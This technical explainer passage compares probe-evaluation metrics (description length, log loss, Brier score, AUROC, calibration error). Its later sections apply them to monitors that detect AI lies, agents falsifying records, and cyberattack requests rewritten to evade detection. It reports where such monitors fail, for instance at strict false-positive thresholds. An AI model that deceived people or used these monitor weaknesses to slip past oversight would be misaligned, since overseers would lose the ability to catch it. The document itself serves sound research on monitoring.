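Voita and Titov tested description length with Hewitt and Liang's control labels, which assign each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same in every sentence. Li and Subramani also used random labels of this kind to detect memorisation.

The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose layer 0 represents each word without its context. The table gives the accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers and the length of the online code in kilobits.

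| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random control tags than on the real part-of-speech tags, but the control tags needed a code 1.7 times as long. The two scores are better understood as measuring different things, although Voita and Titov say that description length is right here and accuracy is wrong. A word's identity fully determines its control tag, but its part of speech can depend on the sentence, as with "run". Context-free vectors can therefore hold more information about control tags than about parts of speech, as the accuracies suggest. The code lengths show that the probe needs much more data to extract the information about control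 tags.

Confident errors by early probes are unlikely to explain the gap. The compression figures imply more than 900,000 labelled words, so even the smallest training set had about 900 words. Even if the first trained probe averaged a log loss of 5 bits per word, its block would add less than 5 kilobits to the total.

Voita and Titov also computed a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights directly and spends fewer bits on weights whose exact values matter little. This code scores the probe on its own training labels, so confident errors on held-out data don't affect its length. At layer 0, it took 163 kilobits for the real labels and 267 for the control labels, similar to the lengths from the online code. The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At the same layer, the probe's two hidden layers went from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real labels,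 and to 214 and 137 for the control labels.

The code lengths were also more stable than the accuracies. At layer 0, the online code was shorter for the real labels than for the control labels with all ten probe sizes and depths, but accuracy was higher for the control labels in eight of the ten cases. With real labels, the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 reversed when the random seed changed (97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% and 97.48% with another), while their code lengths remained clearly different.

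### Is description length more sensitive than accuracy?

Voita and Titov's second test replaced the weights above ELMo's layer 0 with random ones. On part-of-speech tagging, in a somewhat different setup, layer 1 of the trained network gave 97.8% accuracy and a code length of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the random version. They take the larger gap in code length as evidence that accuracy does not show the difference between the networks.

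Much of that contrast comes from reporting accuracy instead of error. The random network's code was 1.5 times as long, but its error rate was 2.0 times as high (4.3% versus 2.2%). Across all seven tasks, the ratio of error rates at layer 1 ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 and the ratio of code lengths from 1.3 to 1.9, so the error rate was about as sensitive as the code length in this test. The control labels are stronger evidence for description length because there the two scores rank the tasks in opposite orders.

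Description length can also detect differences that disappear with enough training data. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, networks that saw only red and networks that also saw the irrelevant colours did about equally well on held-out images. But the online code for the red-only network was about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter, and most of the difference came from the first 2,000 or so examples. The early blocks provide the useful evidence about ease of learning, but overconfidence is also most likely in those blocks.

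### Calibrating the early probes

Researchers can calibrate each probe before it encodes its block. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) recommends this because networks may overfit severely on the first few examples. Bornschein and colleagues describe a version for block-by-block codes that trains each probe on 90% of the labels sent so far and uses the other 10% to set its temperature. Bob already has all of these labels, so Alice doesn't have to send anything extra.

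They measured the benefit with networks that learned continuously from small batches of images. They used each batch first to test the network, then to adjust the temperature, and finally to train the network. Calibration shortened the code by 2% to 3%, from 46,700 to 45,900 bits on CIFAR-10 and from 149,200 to 145,300 on CIFAR-100 (converted from nats). Those datasets have 50,000 training images each, so the data-poor stage was a small part of the total. In the example above, with 800 labels, calibrating the first two probes perfectly would shorten the code by 31%. However, 10% of 50 labels is only five, which is hardly enough to fit a temperature.

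Calibration also matters for control labels. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time-series model, says that a good probe should fail to compress control labels, giving a code about as long as the uniform code or longer. But a two-label probe that is right on 80% of the control labels and always assigns 99.9% probability to its predicted label has a log loss of about 2 bits per label, twice the uniform length. Judged by code length alone, this probe would seem unable to memorise. The study also treats high accuracy on control labels as a sign of memorisation, which would catch this case.

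### Subtracting the final loss

Voita and Titov split the online code length into two parts by subtracting the total log loss of the probe trained on all the data and interpreting the remainder as the description length of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this reading with a proof that the remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. Because the remainder is only an upper bound, confident errors by early probes can increase it without making the final probe more complex.

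Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply a similar subtraction to fine-tuning language models. They subtract the final model's log loss on test data, multiplied by the number of training labels, and interpret the difference as the generalisable information that the model absorbed. They want to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one.

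Overconfidence can raise or lower this measure. If the final probe in the 800-label example has a test loss of 0.286 bits, the excess is 313 bits when the early probes are overconfident and 145 bits when they are calibrated, even though the final probe is the same. Overconfidence in the final probe lowers the excess because it raises the amount subtracted. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that training for too long can make the excess negative.

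They also argue that random labels should give an excess of about zero, because memorising them leaves the test loss at log₂ C. That holds only if the model stays unsure about new examples. With two classes and random labels, a model that assigns 99% probability to one class on every new example has an average test loss of 3.3 bits instead of 1, so its excess could be far below zero. A control experiment with random labels would therefore partly test the model's calibration.

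### Avoiding the probe's probabilities

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object to using probe losses to measure information, because the losses depend on the target's complexity and scale and need not track mutual information. When the target is a label, subtracting the label entropy addresses part of this objection, but it does not correct for differences in how well probes fit.

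Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead compress groups of a language model's activations into a small set of discrete codes, count how often pairs of codes occur together, and compute mutual information from the counts. Their method doesn't use a probe that assigns probabilities to labels, so a few confident errors can't dominate the result. However, the compression discards information, and the size of the code set limits how high the estimate can go, so they interpret only relative differences within an experiment. Their measure also doesn't show how much data or what kind of probe is needed to extract a property. Researchers use V-information or description length for that purpose.

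## Brier score, AUROC and fixed false-positive rates

Under log loss, one confident error can outweigh any number of correct predictions. The Brier score reduces that influence by capping the penalty for each example, while still using the probe's probabilities. AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate reduce it by using only the probe's ranking of the examples.

### Proper scoring rules

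A scoring rule turns stated probabilities and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating anything else gives a worse expected score.

Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with a true probability of 80%, the average penalty is 0.32 for stating 80% but only 0.20 for stating 100%, so overconfidence gets a better score. Squaring the distance fixes the problem, because the average penalty for stating 80% falls to 0.16 while the average for stating 100% stays at 0.20.

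Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because a probe that gives the right label gets the same credit at 51% as at 99.9999%. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, so a probe gets the best expected score on either one only by outputting the true probabilities. They can still rank two imperfect probes differently.

### The case for the log score

With three or more labels, log loss is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the true label. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, credits this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. Their proof assumed that the rule is differentiable, but McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

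Other rules also depend on how a probe divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. Suppose one probe gives the true label 46% and two wrong labels 27% each, while another gives the true label 48% and the wrong ones 45% and 7%. The second probe has the lower log loss (1.06 bits against 1.12) because it gives the true label more probability. But its squared errors add up to 0.48, against 0.44 for the first probe, so the squared rule ranks it lower. Bickel notes that students scored this way would probably find it unfair.

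This argument doesn't apply to probes with two labels, because the probability of one label determines the probability of the other. On any single example, every strictly proper scoring rule therefore gives a better score to the probe that assigned more probability to the true label. The rules can still rank probes differently by average score, because they weight large and small errors differently.

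Unlike other scores, log loss is also the number of bits per label in the codes described in the previous section, and subtracting it from the label entropy gives a lower bound on mutual information. In Bayesian terms, if someone trusts two probes' probabilities equally before a test, and one has a total log loss 10 bits lower, the odds in its favour afterwards are 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. On this view, confident errors deserve a large penalty, because an event to which a probe assigned almost no probability is strong evidence against that probe's probabilities.

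### Selten's objection

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objects that the log score is hypersensitive to tiny probabilities. Stated probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion are almost equal, but if the event happens, the penalty for the second is about 10 bits larger. A theory that is excellent everywhere else gets an infinitely bad score if it gives zero probability to one event that occurs.

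Selten prefers a neutral rule, meaning one where stating r when the truth is p adds as much to the expected loss as stating p when the truth is r. The log score is not neutral. As shown earlier, stating 0.01% when the truth is 4% adds 0.29 bits, while the reverse adds 0.06. With squared distances, both errors add 0.0016. Selten proved that the quadratic rule is the only neutral one.

Whether hypersensitivity is a flaw depends on whether anyone acts on tiny probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish that makes this precise for two labels. Suppose a user raises an alarm whenever the stated probability of "positive" exceeds a threshold q. That threshold is the best choice for someone to whom a false alarm costs q and a missed positive costs 1 − q. If a probe gives a positive example probability p, every user with a threshold above p misses it. Adding up their costs,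 with a weight w(q) for each threshold, gives the penalty:

penalty = ∫ (1 − q) w(q) dq, for q from p to 1

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)², the squared distance. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)) gives −ln p, the log loss in nats. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1.

If a probe gives a positive example a probability of one in a million, its log loss on that example is 19.9 bits. Half of that loss comes from decision thresholds below one in a thousand. Someone watching for a rare catastrophe might well use such a threshold, but someone asking whether a vector encodes grammatical number would not. In the second case, half of the penalty comes from decisions that nobody would make.

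The choice between log and quadratic scoring may matter less for people than for probes. Bickel examined five years of exams in which 1,030 Stanford students assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers. The two rules ranked the students in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.991. In an older weather-forecasting experiment with 30 participants, the correlation was 0.876. The Stanford students knew that the log rule would determine their marks, so they had good reason to avoid near-zero probabilities. The weather forecasters were scored with the quadratic rule, so they had less reason to avoid them. Training does not discourage an overfitted probe from assigning near-zero probabilities on new examples.

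### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared distance between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of "positive" for example i, and yᵢ is 1 if the example is positive and 0 if it is negative. Lower scores are better, and no example can add more than 1 to the sum. Some authors sum the squared distances over all labels, which doubles the score when there are two labels and raises the maximum to 2.

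If a probe always states confidence c in its chosen label and is right with frequency a, its Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The second term is the penalty for miscalibration. The table shows this formula's values for probes A and B from the earlier comparison, with two balanced labels.

| Probe | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Information estimate (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
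| A | 90% | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| A, recalibrated | 90% | 90% | 0.531 | 0.090 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0.278 | 0.160 |

The Brier score ranks probe A above probe B, the reverse of the log-score ranking. Overconfidence removes almost all of probe A's information estimate but adds only 0.01 to its Brier score. Even if probe A were completely certain every time, its Brier score would be 0.100, which is its error rate.

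Torrielli and colleagues asked activation oracles to name a concealed word. The oracle based on Gemma-2-9B gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 on essentially every answer and was right 21.7% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.783, equal to its error rate. Its log loss was 26.0 bits (18.02 nats), which matches a software floor of 10^−10 on the probabilities. A floor of 10^−15 would raise the log loss to 39 bits but leave the Brier score unchanged.

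The Brier score also has a baseline of f(1 − f), which a probe gets by always predicting the label frequency f. This is 0.25 for balanced labels and 0.197 for the English nouns. A probe that is always fully certain but right on only 70% of balanced examples scores 0.30, worse than the 0.25 baseline, so the Brier score does detect serious overconfidence.

The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If one example in 1,000 is positive, always predicting 0% gives a Brier score of 0.001000, and always predicting the correct 0.1% gives 0.000999. The difference is negligible, although predicting 0% means assigning no probability to events that happen. The log loss is infinite for the 0% prediction and 0.011 bits per example for the 0.1% prediction.

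### AUROC and rescaling

Many probes serve as detectors, which flag an example if its score is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of positives flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting as half.

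Any strictly increasing rescaling g of a probe's scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because a threshold of g(t) on the new scores flags the same examples as a threshold of t on the old ones. AUROC and the detection rate at a given false-positive rate therefore stay the same. Multiplying a probe's log-odds by 10 or 1,000, or dividing them by a temperature, changes neither measure. If probe A errs equally often on both labels, its AUROC is 0.90 regardless of how confident its predictions are.

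Rounding can break this rule. In double precision, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 53 bits, and in single precision this happens at about 24 bits. A very overconfident probe can then give many examples the same top score. Researchers can avoid these ties by ranking examples by their log-odds.

### Why a high AUROC can hide poor detection

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest answers uses just the first hundredth of that range. If the AUROC is A, the detection rate at a false-positive rate f could be as low as

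1 − (1 − A)/f

or zero if this is negative. The reason is that the area can't exceed f times the detection rate at f, plus the whole of the remaining width, 1 − f. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore guarantees nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Confident errors affect AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate only through their rank. Suppose that, out of 1,000 honest answers, 11 score above every lie and the other 989 score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.989. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can flag at most 10 honest answers, so the threshold must fall among those 11 scores and the detector catches no lies. Raising the 11 scores further would change neither measure, but it would worsen the log loss.

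*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, shows how steeply detection can drop at low false-positive rates. The researchers replayed records of agents' actions through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on its activations. On records from Gemini agents, their probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the records containing falsification at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If the scores for both classes followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply about 71% detection at 1%. This comparison is rough because the false-positive rate is measured per agent turn and the detection rate per record.

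### Rare positives

Neither AUROC nor the false-positive rate depends on how common positives are, which makes results from different test sets easier to compare. But the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 that contain lies and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. On a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

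The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest examples. With only 2,000, a 1% limit depends on the 20 highest-scoring honest examples, and a 0.01% limit allows no false alarms.

Calibrated probabilities also depend on how rare positives are. If a probe is calibrated on balanced data, and positives then become one in 10,000 without otherwise changing, the correct log-odds fall by 13.3 bits for every example. A probe that keeps its old probabilities will have a worse log loss than one that corrects them, but the same AUROC.

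### Deception probes in Llama-3.3-70B

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared lie detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four openly available models. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. This dataset contains 139 lies from Llama-3.3-70B.

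Al Zami and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on layer 40 of the model, using statements the model made under honest and deceptive instructions. On the hardest dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples within one dataset, so it doesn't show where their scores lie relative to this threshold, which was set on different data.

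Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, but so are 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Its false-positive rate is 6.75%, so meeting a 1% limit would mean leaving most denials unflagged. A probe that mainly detects denials could therefore have a high AUROC but be of little use at a strict threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen to flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers. The table compares the results with AUROC averaged over five datasets.

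| Detector | Mean AUROC | Lies caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and knowledge directions combined | 0.906 | 38% |
| Persona direction | 0.899 | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 21% |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.778 | 32% |

The persona direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones. The knowledge direction comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same denial. The knowledge direction has a higher AUROC than the logistic-regression probe but catches a third fewer lies at the strict threshold. The combined detector and the persona direction are statistically indistinguishable by AUROC, but the persona direction catches more lies at that threshold. A researcher choosing a monitor by AUROC could easily pick one that catches fewer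 lies.

### How Google DeepMind selects Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash by minimising log loss, but used a different loss to choose among them. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data:

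- False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50.
- Missed attacks had a weight of 5.
- False positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2.

The same weighted error was used to set each probe's threshold. It gives confident errors no extra weight, so a probe's probabilities affect its selection only by determining which examples fall above the threshold.

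These weights apply to error rates, not to individual errors. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, weighting the ordinary false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate would make one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

An earlier version of the loss gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The table shows how the choice of weight affected the probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments.

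| Error on test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Missed attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The weights also affected which kind of detector looked better. With a weight of 1, the probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests (0.88% against 1.32%). With a weight of 5, Flash had the lower error (2.04% against 2.64%), though at more than 10,000 times the cost. Flash gave the same answers in both comparisons.

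Kramár and colleagues had sometimes used a strict limit on the false-positive rate instead, but found the resulting jumps confusing. Under a strict limit, one extra false alarm can disqualify a probe that is otherwise much better. A weighted error changes gradually, but someone has to decide in advance how many false alarms a missed attack is worth.

They also combined the probe with Flash, so that the probe decided the cases with very high or very low scores and Flash reviewed the roughly 8% in between. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large. Confident errors are the probe's most harmful mistakes in this arrangement, because Flash never reviews them.

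### Expected calibration error

Someone who wants to read a probe's output as a probability needs to know how well it is calibrated, which AUROC can't show. The expected calibration error (ECE) from the earlier sections measures this, often with ten confidence groups of equal width:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Probe A's predictions all fall into one group, with 90% accuracy and 99.9% confidence, so its ECE is 0.099.

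ECE is not a strictly proper score, because a predictor that always outputs the label frequency gets a perfect ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. A probe that is barely better than chance can therefore have a very low ECE if its probabilities stay close to the overall frequency. Errors within a group can also cancel. Suppose a group contains two equal sets of examples. If a probe assigns 81% confidence to the first set and is right on 89% of it, and assigns 89% to the second and is right on 81%, the group adds nothing to the ECE even though the probe is more confident where it is less accurate.

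Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used both AUROC and ECE and listed the Brier score among their metrics. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to predict news events and state its confidence. They trained probes on its activations to predict whether each forecast would be correct, then compared the best-calibrated probe design with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 forecasts.

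The probe and the model's stated confidence had almost identical AUROCs, at 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe's ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 93%, the model was right 70% of the time, and at 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues also used ECE to choose the probe's design. Probes that learned to weight some tokens more than others ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, so they chose a design with similar AUROC and better calibration.

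Sarfati and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. On competition mathematics, the methods ranked differently by AUROC than by ECE. The probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, but recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143.

### When ranking and calibration separate

Torrielli and colleagues' activation oracles show the same separation more clearly. Two of their confidence measures, the probability of the answer and the agreement among 20 sampled answers, don't come from probes, but they can be scored the same way, with "the answer is correct" as the label. Each row of the table covers 6,000 answers. The log losses are converted from nats, and the information estimates are calculated here from the accuracies and log losses.

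| Oracle and measure | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | Information estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, probability of the answer | 41.4% | 0.840 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 1.05 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, agreement among answers | 40.2% | 0.829 | 0.057 | 0.163 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, probability of the answer | 21.7% | 0.666 | 0.037 | 0.162 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

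The probability of the answer has a far better ECE on Gemma-2-9B than on Qwen3-8B, but a far better AUROC on Qwen3-8B, where it is usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The low ECE on Gemma-2-9B is less impressive than it looks, because giving every answer a confidence of 21.7% would have reduced it to zero.

On Qwen3-8B, the measure is underconfident because an oracle can word the same answer in many ways, and the probability of one wording is only part of the probability of the answer. This makes the information estimate slightly negative, even though the measure separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.840. Agreement among sampled answers separates them about equally well and is much better calibrated, which raises the estimate to 0.25 bits.

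The Brier scores in the last two rows are nearly equal, but they have different baselines. Always predicting the overall accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.240 on Qwen3-8B and 0.170 on Gemma-2-9B. Agreement improves on this baseline by 32% on Qwen3-8B, while the probability of the answer improves on it by only 5% on Gemma-2-9B.
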